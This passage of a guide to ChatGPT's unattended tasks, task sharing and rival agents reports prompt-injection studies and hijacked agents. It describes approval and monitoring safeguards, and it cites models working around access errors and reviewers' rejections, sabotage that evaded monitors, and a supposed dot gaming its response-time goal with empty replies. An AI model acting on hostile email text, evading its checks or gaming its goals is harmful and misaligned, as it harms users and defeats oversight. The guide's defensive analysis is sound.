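| LivePI, all 169 attacks | Five models | 10.7% to 29.6% |
| LivePI, 50 email attacks | Five models | 2% to 20% |
| LivePI, 15 group-chat attacks | Five models | 100% |

Against the most resistant model, 18 of the 169 attacks succeeded, and 15 of those were messages in a group chat. In these, someone the agent had no reason to trust addressed it directly, and it did as they asked. OpenClaw may have presented these messages to the model as user instructions. ChatGPT's Slack tasks have a separate stored prompt, so the model should be more likely to treat a channel message as content to read rather than an instruction to follow. The 100% figure is still a good reason to be careful with channels that include people from outside the company.

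None of these studies tested ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks. In the LivePI email tests, a user's request started the run, and the agent found the hostile email while carrying it out. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep working between conversations, describes when an agent should act on its own as "barely studied". It also points out that permission can go out of date, because an action the user authorised last week may no longer be allowed today.

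Attacks have succeeded against other agents in use that outsiders can trigger. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* mentions that security researchers hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs when something changes in a code project. All three companies paid the researchers but published no advisories. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office, to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. These cases don't show how often such attacks would succeed against ChatGPT.

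Work offers several models besides Astra, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and Astra's scores shouldn't be used to judge a task that runs on one of them.

### How much a sender filter helps

A filter on the client's address stops most strangers from starting the designer's task. This has little downside if the task concerns one known client. If the designer wants the task to answer new enquiries, however, the filter would block them, because nobody can list the addresses of future clients.

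A subject filter is much weaker as protection, because anyone can write "Invoice" or "Project update" in a subject line.

A sender filter also can't block every hostile message. An attacker who has broken into the client's mailbox can write from the right address. The client may unknowingly forward a hostile message or attach a file from someone else. Once the run starts, ChatGPT may also search the mailbox for background and open emails that the filter never checked. A prompt that limits the task to reading the message that started it should reduce that exposure, but again only if the model follows the prompt.

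Trust in the sender may make an attack more effective. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested emails that appeared to come from people the agent had reason to trust. Early designs failed, partly because the agent checked claims in the emails against other files and found contradictions. But requests for confidential data succeeded most often when the sender appeared to be the user's team lead or direct manager. A filter that admits only the boss's emails therefore blocks nearly all other senders but still admits the kind of email that agents are most likely to obey.

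### What read-only access can't prevent

If ChatGPT can only read, a hostile email can't make it reply to the client, delete files or pay a bill. Limiting it to reading reduces the possible harm the most, and the designer gives up only automatic replies.

Reading can still cause harm in two ways. First, ChatGPT might write a false summary, such as one that presents a fraudulent change of bank details as genuine. The designer can guard against this by opening the original email before paying anyone. Second, ChatGPT might pass on private information it finds in Gmail if it has another way to send it, such as a request to an outside website. A summary task that does not need the web should therefore not use it, and it is sensible to clear signed-in browser sessions that are no longer needed.

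OpenAI offers a stronger restriction called Lockdown Mode, which it opened to all logged-in users on 4 June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits the requests ChatGPT can make to outside services. Web browsing uses saved copies of pages, and agent mode, deep research and file downloads stop working. These limits make it harder for private data to leave ChatGPT after it reads hostile text, but they don't stop it from reading that text.

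Lockdown Mode is probably too restrictive for event-triggered tasks. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and write actions in apps when they conflict with its protections. OpenAI doesn't say what happens to existing tasks, but a task that reads new email through a live Gmail connection may well stop working. The mode makes more sense for someone who handles very sensitive information and can do without such tasks.

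### How often people approve the wrong action

With approvals, the designer can keep the task that answers messages and still check each reply. This works only if the designer reads each reply before approving it, and several studies suggest that people often approve without reading.

The best figures come from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment. Participants who reviewed an AI agent's actions as it worked approved 96 of 238 requests (40.3%) for actions that went beyond the job. At that rate, asking for approval would stop about 60% of unwanted actions, which is useful but much less than most users would expect from a safety check.

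In the first 94 responses the researchers analysed, participants who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions individually. They also approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that still reached them. This higher approval rate doesn't prove that writing rules made people careless, because the rules determined which requests they saw.

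The designer may do better than these participants, since a reply to a familiar client is easier to judge than an unfamiliar request in an experiment. But an attacker will try to make the action look routine, and the designer may see the approval request on a phone hours after the email arrived.

People also get tired of permission requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read the requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. In 105 of them, the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the problem. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the request gave too little information to judge it in 31 (some reports involved both).

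A ChatGPT user makes the same complaint in *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. They use ChatGPT to update project records in Notion and say they approve the same kind of change every time. They ask for permissions limited to, for example, one particular action, selected pages or the next 30 minutes. The experiment with 16 people supports this idea, since participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often with a tool that suggested them. ChatGPT's four settings don't include "replies to this client only", so the designer has to choose between approving every reply and giving much broader permission.

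*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, suggests that users who approve many requests in a row may do so out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the job, and not necessarily because they trust the agent. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent kept trying other ways to do the same thing, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

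OpenAI has measured this kind of persistence. When the models met a barrier such as an access error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In a separate test, where a second model had just rejected an action, Sol tried to get past the rejection 5% of the time and Astra never did. Both tests ran without the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products.

Approvals also depend partly on whether the model asks for them when it should. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and get the user's consent. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, where every job could be done safely. The policy cut the share of runs with an unwanted outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of sending messages without permission fell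 from 1.7% to 1.4%. In this test, using Astra instead of Sol reduced unwanted outcomes more than adding the policy did.

One way to reduce fatigue is to ask users only about risky actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review published in May, found that this was the only approach claimed to combine strong security with few interruptions, and that no product had adopted it. "Allow low-risk actions", which OpenAI introduced a month later, looks like an attempt to use this approach. OpenAI hasn't published how often ChatGPT mistakes a risky action for a safe one.

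For most client emails, the designer is better off with a sender filter, read access and a draft in the conversation. They have to read each draft before sending it, but they would have to read a reply before approving it anyway. Automatic replies make more sense for fixed messages with no private content, such as a confirmation that an enquiry has arrived.

### Controls for workplaces and health data

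Workplace administrators can set limits that members can't override. In Enterprise and Edu, they can turn event-triggered tasks on or off. They also control which apps members can use, what those apps can do and when ChatGPT asks before acting, as OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains.

Unlike personal settings, the action controls let administrators make access strictly read-only in apps that support it. With reading enabled and writing disabled, ChatGPT can't send a reply even if an employee would have approved it. Administrators can also decide what happens when an app gains new actions. If they allow only new read actions, an update can't give existing tasks the power to change things. For apps without these controls, administrators have to allow or block the whole app.

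Apps are on by default in Business. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set, and apps that OpenAI adds later are generally off. In Enterprise, administrators can also exclude some content, such as particular shared drives in Google Drive or Outlook emails with certain confidentiality labels. Excluding sensitive documents protects them from a hijacked task, but it also prevents legitimate tasks from using them.

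For organisations, OpenAI's July launch post also describes Auto-review, in which another model checks important actions in connected tools before they happen. It is mainly meant to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. OpenAI hasn't published Auto-review's error rate for event-triggered tasks.

OpenAI's Business Associate Agreement doesn't cover event-triggered tasks, and the company tells customers not to use them to send, store or process protected health information. In the United States, a company that handles patient data for a hospital or clinic usually signs such an agreement, a contract that sets out how it must protect the data.

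This rules out some uses that seem harmless. A clinic might want ChatGPT to sort emails about appointments, but the clinic can't control what patients write. Someone asking to move an appointment may mention their diagnosis, and the task would process it before anyone at the clinic had read the email. Administrators may see a warning about health information when they enable an app, but accepting it doesn't extend the agreement or authorise the app to process patient data.

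Event-triggered tasks are also unavailable in FedRAMP workspaces, which follow the US government's security rules for cloud services. On personal accounts, clock tasks can use information from ChatGPT Health, but a change in someone's health data can't start a task.

### When OpenAI's monitoring stops a conversation

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it also began monitoring all external use of the model that involves tools for signs that an agent had gone beyond its instructions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists accessing sensitive data, transferring it, and making destructive changes as examples of what can cause an interruption. A successful prompt injection could easily involve one of these.

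If ChatGPT pauses the conversation, the user can open "Review findings", compare the explanation with what they asked for, and continue if the option is available. In some cases, including on mobile, ChatGPT ends the conversation without a detailed explanation and the user can't resume it. OpenAI then recommends checking the work the agent has already done. An interruption may come after a harmful action and doesn't undo it. Workspace owners can have alerts sent to their own systems, which helps when nobody is watching a run.

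OpenAI doesn't explain how an interruption affects a scheduled task. Since ChatGPT posts each run in the same conversation, a run that ends the conversation might also prevent later runs. A false alarm could stop the designer's client summaries until the designer noticed and created a new task.

The monitoring can also fail. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage that its monitors missed. This is a less immediate risk for the designer than approving a bad reply, because a hostile email would first have to get Astra to follow its instructions. OpenAI describes the monitoring only for Astra models, so a task that uses another model may run without it.

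## Sharing a task and keeping records of it

Suppose the designer and a freelance copywriter are rebranding a bakery, and the client emails both of them. The designer has a task that summarises the client's emails every weekday at 8 am, and the copywriter wants one too. The designer can share the task by sending a link to its written instructions, which ChatGPT can use to create a separate task that reads the copywriter's own Gmail. The copywriter doesn't get the designer's summaries or access to the designer's mailbox.

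### From the designer's task to the copywriter's

The designer finds the task on the Scheduled page, opens its menu and selects "Share". ChatGPT displays the details for review. When the designer selects "Copy link", ChatGPT saves a copy of those details, which OpenAI calls a snapshot, and the link leads to that copy. Users can share active and paused tasks, but not completed ones. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, sharing is available across ChatGPT's plans, including Free and Go.

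The copywriter can read the snapshot as soon as they open the link, but must sign in to schedule the task. A screen called "Shared with you" then lets them change the instructions or the schedule. Once they select "Schedule task", ChatGPT starts a new conversation and creates the task in their account, where it counts towards their limit on active tasks. The new task uses the copywriter's Gmail connection and permissions.

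To schedule a shared event-triggered task, the recipient also needs access to Work and their own connection to the app, so someone with a free account can read such a task but can't schedule it. Nobody can use a link to schedule a task that runs only on the creator's computer.

Sharing a task is a poor way to arrange holiday cover because the copy reads a different mailbox. If the client writes only to the designer that week, the copywriter's task finds nothing. Forwarding the emails by hand may not help either, because they would come from the designer's address, not the client's.

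### What the link reveals

Suppose the designer's instructions say: "Summarise yesterday's emails from Ruth Hale at Hillside Bakery. She owes me £2,400, so put anything about payment first. Flag any mention of the Leeds branch, which is secret until March." The link would then include the following:

| Part of the task | In the link? | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | "Hillside Bakery: overdue invoice" |
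| Instructions | Yes, in full | The client's name, her debt and the secret branch |
| Schedule and original time zone | Yes | Weekdays at 8 am, London time |
| ChatGPT mode or model | Sometimes | The model the designer chose |
| Creator's profile name | No | The designer's name |
| Chats and earlier results | No | Past summaries |
| Saved memories and custom instructions | No | The designer's preferred format for summaries |
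| Files | No | The contract with the bakery |
| Connected-app data and credentials | No | The client's emails and the designer's access to Gmail |

The client's emails stay private, but anyone who opens the link can read about the debt and the new branch. The title may reach even more people, because messaging apps can show it in link previews. Someone in a group chat could learn about the overdue invoice without opening the link.

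Leaving out the designer's name doesn't provide much anonymity. Anyone who knows who is rebranding Hillside Bakery can work out who "me" is.

OpenAI warns users not to put health information, financial details, passwords, account numbers or other sensitive information in a shared task's title or instructions. This can be hard to follow because people often write a task for themselves and decide to share it months later. ChatGPT may also have worded the stored instructions itself, so they could include a detail the user has forgotten mentioning. The task's creator should therefore read the whole text in the Share window, even if they remember their original request.

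OpenAI's list of what a shared link includes doesn't mention the trigger or condition of an event-triggered task. A copy of the task would hardly work without them, so it is safest to assume that a filter containing the client's email address is also readable through the link.

### Who can open the link

Anyone with a link shared from a personal account can view the task. The designer can't restrict the link to the copywriter or set an expiry date, and the copywriter can forward it. OpenAI doesn't intend search engines to index these pages, but if somebody posts the link in a public forum, anyone who sees it there can open the page.

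Links from a Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspace open only for eligible members of the same workspace. This prevents accidental leaks to outsiders but doesn't restrict access to one team. If the designer worked at a large agency, a colleague with no connection to the bakery could still read about its debt.

Members of Business and Enterprise workspaces can view a task shared from a personal account, but they can't schedule it in their workspace. They could still copy its text into a new task, so the rule mainly stops them from adopting outside instructions with a couple of clicks.

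Enterprise and Edu administrators can turn off sharing with a permission called "Share chats and scheduled tasks in the workspace". Members then can't create task links or schedule tasks from them. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that this doesn't remove scheduled tasks themselves. An organisation can't use the permission to block shared tasks without also blocking shared chats. Business has no equivalent setting, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, and each member has to delete their own links.

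### Editing and deleting a shared task

If the designer later removes the debt from the instructions, the link still shows the old version. To update it, the designer has to open the Share window and select "Copy link" again. The address stays the same, but it now leads to the new version. None of this affects a task that the copywriter has already scheduled:

| What the designer does | What happens to the link | What happens to the copywriter's task |
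|---|---|---|
| Edits the original task | It still shows the old version | Nothing |
| Selects "Copy link" again | It shows the new version | Nothing |
| Deletes the link | It stops working | Nothing |
| Deletes the original task | It stops working | Nothing |
| Deletes the original task's chat | It keeps working, though the original task pauses | Nothing |

This makes it risky to remove private details only while copying the link. The designer could remove the sensitive sentences, copy the link for the copywriter, and then put the sentences back. The link wouldn't show them until the designer selected "Copy link" again, perhaps to send the task to a photographer. That would update the snapshot, and the copywriter's old link would also show the debt and the Leeds branch.

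A separate, neutral version of the task avoids the problem. The designer can share this version while it is paused, so it doesn't have to take up a task slot. But they shouldn't delete it while people still need the link.

It's worth deleting a link that contains something private, but the copywriter may already have read the details, saved them or scheduled a task that includes them. To remove the debt from the copywriter's version, the designer has to ask the copywriter to edit or delete it.

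Deleting old chats removes shared links to those chats but not links to tasks. Users can find both kinds of link in Settings, under Data controls, and delete them individually or all at once. When a user closes an account, OpenAI deletes the shared chat links, but it tells users to delete their task links first. This suggests that task links may survive, and the former user would then have no account from which to delete them.

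Separate copies also make it hard to correct a mistake in the instructions, because each colleague has to fix their own version. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced team tasks for Enterprise workspaces, in which authorised colleagues see the same results and edit the same instructions. A team task can use a connection that the company has approved for the whole team, so it doesn't depend on one person's account. A team task is usually better than a shared link for a weekly project report. A shared link makes more sense when each person wants the task to read their own mailbox.

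### What to check before scheduling someone else's task

The main risk for the recipient is that the task does something they don't want. Suppose a stranger shares a task called "Tidy my inbox", and its long instructions include a line telling ChatGPT to forward every invoice to an outside address. Unlike a prompt injection, that line becomes part of the recipient's own instructions once they schedule the task, so ChatGPT has less reason to treat it as suspicious. An approval request might still stop the forwarding, but deleting the line before scheduling the task is much safer.

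The recipient should read every sentence and look especially for anything that sends, deletes or publishes information. They should also ask which apps the task needs, since a task that summarises the news, for example, does not need to read Gmail.

A friend's recommendation is weak evidence that a shared task is safe, because the creator can change what the link shows after the friend has read it. Once the recipient has scheduled a copy, the creator can't change that copy.

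OpenAI advises people to confirm that a shared task's link is on the chatgpt.com domain and comes from someone they trust. The domain shows that the page belongs to ChatGPT, but any user can write the instructions on it. Recipients can report a harmful task from its page, if the option appears there, or use OpenAI's content reporting form.

Even honest instructions may need changes:

- **Schedule.** If the copywriter lives in New York, 8 am in London is normally 3 am there. OpenAI tells recipients to adjust the schedule for their own time zone if needed.
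- **Personal references.** "She owes me £2,400" would tell ChatGPT that the client owes the money to the copywriter.
- **Missing context.** An instruction to "use my usual format" may depend on the designer's saved memories, which the copywriter doesn't have.
- **Usage.** The copy may keep the designer's choice of model, and a demanding model could use up the copywriter's allowance faster than they expect.

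The recipient can check for the last three problems by testing the instructions in an ordinary chat, but should first remove any step that sends or deletes anything.

### What company records include

Enterprise and Edu organisations can retrieve workspace data through OpenAI's Compliance API, an interface for software that monitors or archives what employees do in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* lists the main uses as finding evidence for legal cases, preventing leaks of sensitive data, and detecting security threats.

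The API includes scheduled tasks but not shared task links or their snapshots. OpenAI described the same gap in October 2026, and it remained in early December. Personal data exports have a larger gap, which also hasn't changed since October:

| Record | Compliance API | Personal data export |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled tasks | Yes | No |
| Shared task links and snapshots | No | No |

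Suppose the designer and the copywriter work at an agency with an Enterprise workspace, and somebody leaks the bakery's plans for Leeds. An investigator could search the agency's scheduled tasks for "Leeds" and find the designer's task. The copywriter's version should appear too, because it is a separate, ordinary task. But the API wouldn't show that the designer had created a link, and OpenAI doesn't describe any record of who opened one. A colleague who read the instructions without scheduling them might leave no trace the agency could find.

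The task record could also be misleading. If the designer had removed the sentence about Leeds after copying the link, the record would show the edited instructions, but the link would still show the original ones.

Conversation logs may fill part of this gap, because ChatGPT starts a new conversation whenever someone schedules a shared task. The designer may also have sent the link by email or Slack, where the agency has separate records. But OpenAI keeps compliance logs for only 30 days. An agency that discovers the leak six weeks later will have the relevant logs only if it has been downloading them continuously.

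Task records may need regular copying too. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview* lists the tables that Fivetran, a company that moves data between business systems, can retrieve. One is USER_AUTOMATION, which presumably holds scheduled tasks, but there is no table for shared task links. Fivetran adds new entries to most of its log tables as they appear, but imports USER_AUTOMATION again at each update. If that table holds only the current version of each task, a sentence that the designer added and removed between two updates would never reach the agency's archive.

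Business customers don't get the Compliance API, and they can't export workspace data or turn off sharing for everyone. A Business customer that needs to know what its employees have shared would have to ask each of them to check their own list of links.

### What a personal export leaves out

Someone with a personal account can use ChatGPT's settings to request a copy of their data. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says the file can take up to seven days to arrive and the download link expires after 24 hours. In July 2026 the page listed this option for Free, Plus, Pro and eligible Edu workspaces but didn't mention Go. It also described a separate Privacy Portal, where people can request their data even if they can't sign in.

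The export lists shared conversation links, with each conversation's title and whether the link is anonymous. It doesn't list shared task links, so a user who checks only the export could wrongly conclude that they have never shared a task. The list under Data controls in ChatGPT's settings includes both kinds of link.

The export leaves out tasks but includes chat history. ChatGPT posts a task's results in its conversation, so the designer's past summaries should be there, as should the original request if the designer made it in a chat. The designer would lose the current wording and schedule, especially if they had edited the task later. They should copy the instructions and schedules into a document before closing the account, which shouldn't take long given the limits on active tasks.

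## Other tools that run AI work unattended

A user can copy a task's instructions into another assistant or another OpenAI product. The same instructions may work there, but each tool has its own rules about what starts a run, which apps it can use and when it needs the user's permission.

### Codex automations and workspace agents

Codex automations are roughly the programmer's equivalent of clock tasks. OpenAI introduced them with the Codex desktop app in February 2026. A programmer could, for example, have Codex sort new bug reports every morning or summarise the tests that failed overnight, then check the results in a review queue. At first, automations ran on the programmer's own computer, so they couldn't run while it was switched off.

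On 29 September, OpenAI launched Codex Cloud, which lets coding tasks continue while the user's computer is asleep. The announcement doesn't mention automations, so it is worth testing a nightly job with the laptop closed before relying on it. The same day, OpenAI released Codex Security Cloud, which scans GitHub repositories on a schedule, checks new commits, and prepares fixes for a person to review. A team mainly concerned with security flaws may prefer this to writing its own pull-request task, though it has to set up billing and permissions first.

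Before August, OpenAI also let teams start work from Slack through workspace agents, which it released as a research preview in April 2026. A team builds these agents and shares them within its organisation. They run in the cloud, on a schedule or in response to requests in Slack, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*. In Slack, a workspace agent responds to a colleague's request, while an event-triggered task can respond to any new message in a channel, including one from a person who doesn't know the task exists.

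### Giving a dot a goal

Someone who wants to keep their internet bill down could schedule a monthly task: "Find my internet bill in Gmail and tell me if it is above £35." Each run checks the bill and reports the result, but the user has to decide what to do if the price has gone up.

With a dot, the user gives a goal and doesn't have to write the steps or choose when each one happens. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot detects an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says the dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user, learns how they like to work and keeps making progress between conversations.

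Part of that progress comes from what OpenAI calls proactive research. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes how a dot reads the user's connected apps in the background, using tools that can't change anything. Dots can also run scheduled checks, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. An early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. A scheduled task could have found the missing invoice too, but only if he had thought to ask for a check.

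Dots also have access to more tools. Each runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, and users can reach it in Slack or Microsoft Teams as well as ChatGPT, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. With permission, a dot can sign in to websites using passwords saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. In the United States, it can pay for purchases the user has approved.

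But a goal leaves more room for error. A user can read a task's instruction and predict roughly what the next run will do, but a dot has to decide what matters, what to do about it and when to look again. In the *ReLiveGym* experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse when it had to choose when to wake up. Astra is a much stronger model, so dots probably do better, but the successes in OpenAI's launch posts don't show how often a dot misses something.

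OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users limit what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check before it acts. A dot's profile page shows what it is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished. Users can remove unwanted jobs there or pause the dot.

A personal dot works for one person, which Reynar considers a weakness. In his example, a supplier emails a new contract renewal date, and the agent that reads the email must also get the date to the colleagues who will act on it. Reynar's company sells a competing product, but the problem is real for anyone who shares work. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also presents specialist dots for organisations. For a routine report that several people need, a team task is probably simpler.

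Dots were expensive at first because a personal account needed Pro until OpenAI brought them to Plus in December. Free and Go subscribers still can't have one, as Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) confirms. OpenAI didn't count dots towards plan allowances for the first month after launch. A Plus subscriber who now moves several tasks to a dot may want to watch how quickly it uses up the allowance.

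### What rival assistants offer

In June 2025, Google gave paying Gemini subscribers scheduled actions, which run at set times, with up to ten active at once. In December 2025, it released Workspace Studio, which lets business customers set up a series of steps that runs when a new email arrives. Gemini can carry out some of the steps.

Microsoft previewed triggers earlier, in November 2024. They let agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents, start work when an email arrived. In September 2025, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released an email assistant only for subscribers to its $200-a-month Max plan. It labelled incoming mail and drafted replies, and users could copy it into an email thread to arrange a meeting. OpenAI plans the same for dots, which will soon get their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents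 to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent, gained scheduled tasks in February 2026, but at launch they ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. In April, Anthropic added routines to Claude Code, its programming tool. Routines run on Anthropic's servers and can start at a set time, after activity on GitHub, or when another program sends a request.

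Meta launched its always-on agent, Muse, on 8 September, three weeks before dots, and Anthropic released its own, Claude Duet, as a research preview on 21 October. Neither Muse nor Duet had reached consumers in Europe by early December, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Muse is the more serious competitor for simple jobs because it is free where available. Keverenge notes that it can watch eBay listings or flag emails the user may have missed, and thinks a Plus subscription makes more sense for people who already do much of their work in ChatGPT.

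The table includes Zapier, a service that connects apps with fixed rules. Limits marked "at launch" may have changed since.

| Tool | Introduced | What can start work | Free users | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT tasks | January 2025; app events August 2026 | Time or an app event | Three active tasks, each at most daily | Hourly by time; 30 event-triggered runs an hour |
| Codex automations | February 2026 | Time | Unknown | Unknown |
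| Dots | September 2026 | A message, a scheduled check or background research | No | Unknown |
| Gemini scheduled actions | June 2025 | Time | Not at launch | Ten active at launch |
| Google Workspace Studio | December 2025 | Time or an event such as a new email | Not at launch | Unknown |
| Copilot Studio agents | November 2024 (preview) | An event such as a new email | Unknown | Unknown |
| Perplexity email assistant | September 2025 | A new email | Not at launch | Unknown |
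| Claude Code routines | April 2026 | Time, GitHub activity or another program | Not at launch | Unknown |
| Claude Duet | October 2026 (preview) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta Muse | September 2026 | Unknown | Yes, in some countries | Unknown |
| Zapier | 2012 | Time or an app event | 100 actions a month in 2025 | Checked for events every 15 minutes on the free plan in 2025 |

### One support inbox, three ways

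A small online kitchenware shop gets about 40 emails a day in its Gmail support account. The owner wants to hear about dangerous products immediately, see all refund requests in one place, and answer everyone else within a day.

In Zapier, the owner could build a rule that looks for new emails containing the word "refund" and posts each one to a Slack channel. The rule has a trigger and an action, much like an event-triggered task, but no AI model reads the email. (Zapier also offers AI steps and agents, which the owner leaves out here.) Four emails show the difference:

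| Customer's email | Fixed rule | What the ChatGPT task should do | What the dot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please refund order 1182." | Posts it | List it as a refund request | List it and check the order, if it can |
| "I'd like my money back." | Misses it | List it as a refund request | List it and check the order, if it can |
| "Do you refund postage?" | Posts it by mistake | Draft an answer | Draft an answer |
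| "My new kettle sparks when I switch it on." | Misses it | Alert the owner | Alert the owner and look for similar complaints |

The owner can improve the rule by adding "money back" and "sparks", but customers will always find other ways to describe a problem. Still, the rule treats the same email the same way every time, so the owner can test it on last month's mail and see exactly which emails it would have caught. Prompt injection also can't work on it, because it only looks for words.

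If eight emails a day contained "refund", the 100 monthly actions on Zapier's 2025 free plan would run out after about twelve days. Checking every 15 minutes would delay each post by seven or eight minutes on average, which hardly matters for a refund.

For the ChatGPT task, the trigger is any new message to the support account, and the owner leaves out the condition because a filter could exclude the sparking kettle. The prompt might say:

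"For each new email, decide whether it reports a safety problem, asks for a refund or needs some other reply. Alert me at once about safety problems. For the rest, draft a reply here, but don't send anything."

This handles wording the owner didn't foresee much better. But the task may classify similar emails differently from one day to the next, and a mistake stated with confidence is harder to spot than a missing keyword. Each email also uses some of the owner's allowance. Forty emails a day is well within the limits on event-triggered runs, though a product recall could easily bring in enough to exceed the hourly limit.

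The task is less convenient if the shop handles its email in Zendesk, a customer-support service. OpenAI's index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, lists a Zendesk plugin, but Zendesk wasn't one of the three apps that could start tasks in August. Unless Zendesk supplies its own events, the shop has to run the task every hour or have notification emails sent to Gmail.

The owner could give a dot the whole job: "Make sure no customer waits more than a day for an answer, and tell me about anything dangerous." Besides sorting each email, the dot might find that three customers have complained about the same kettle, look up the supplier's address and draft a request for a safety check. It could also remind the owner about a customer who has waited since yesterday. The task could do these things too, but only if the owner thought to include them in the prompt.

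However, a dot could meet the one-day target by sending everyone "Thanks, we're looking into it," which would keep waiting times short while problems went unsolved. The owner could define what counts as an answer in the goal and add a Custom Rule that requires approval before the dot sends anything, but that would take almost as much writing as describing the task.

The task is the best starting point for this shop. Emails arrive one at a time and the owner already knows how to sort them, so a dot's freedom to plan adds little until there are follow-ups to manage. It also makes sense to keep a fixed rule for emails containing words such as "sparks", "smoke" or "burn", which would catch some reports of dangerous products even if the task paused without the owner noticing.

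### Letting an AI system answer the customers

None of these set-ups lets an AI system answer customers entirely on its own. OpenAI sells a separate product for that, Presence, which it introduced in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026) reports that Presence processes about 75% of OpenAI's own support requests and matched the quality of human staff within a few weeks of going live.

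The figure suggests that current models can do much of this work if a company prepares them for it, though processing a request isn't the same as solving the customer's problem, and OpenAI knows its own product unusually well. OpenAI requires each company to define what counts as success, set rules for handing a conversation to a person, run simulations and then introduce the agent in stages. Presence currently works only through voice or chat, so it wouldn't suit the shop's inbox. The owner can use the same method on a small scale by testing the prompt on a few dozen old emails, including some awkward ones, before switching on the task.

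### What happens when nobody is there to approve

Suppose the owner lets the AI send replies with approval, and a customer asks for a refund at 2 am. A fixed rule would send its standard reply at once, because the owner approved every future case when building it. ChatGPT may pause the task until the owner wakes up.

xAI, the company behind the Grok assistant, has chosen a different approach for its agent, Grok Bot. Approval requests in a chat wait for an answer, but xAI makes those from unattended work expire after about ten minutes. This applies to scheduled routines, triggers and messages from other bots. The 2 am request would be gone long before breakfast.

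Letting approval requests expire can prevent mistakes. By 8 am the customer may have written again to say that the parcel has arrived, and an owner who approves the old request would refund them anyway. But ten minutes is too short for most people to see a notification at night, or even during a meeting. For a shop, waiting several hours and then rechecking the conversation would be better than either system.

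Grok Bot also checks each action before taking it. Most actions go ahead automatically, while others wait for approval. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the check considers what users ask for in their own messages and doesn't count text from an email or web page as a request. The same rule would help with the shop's inbox, where every email comes from outside. Grok Bot may not always apply this rule reliably, though, and tests of prompt injection in other agents are a reason not to depend on it alone.

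### Which parts of the August release were new

Sharing had its clearest precedent in Zapier, where users could already share a copy of a rule for other people to connect to their own accounts. A shared ChatGPT task link works almost the same way, but the instructions are easier to read because they are in plain English.

App triggers weren't new either. Copilot Studio and Workspace Studio could already respond to email, Claude Code could respond to GitHub, and OpenAI's own workspace agents could answer requests in Slack. Zapier had connected events in many different apps for more than a decade. But most of these tools were made for businesses or programmers, and Perplexity's email assistant cost ten times as much as Plus. The August expansion made triggers cheaper and more convenient. A person with a $20 subscription could describe an event in one sentence to an assistant they already used,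 and get a response that depended on what the incoming message meant.

Free access is the hardest part of the expansion to compare with other tools. Scheduling was not new, but Gemini offered it only to paying customers at launch, so ChatGPT's three free tasks were a good offer by the standards of 2025. However, Zapier's free users had long been able to start work from app events, which ChatGPT's free users still can't do. Two weeks after OpenAI's release, Meta launched Muse, which can watch a user's inbox for free.
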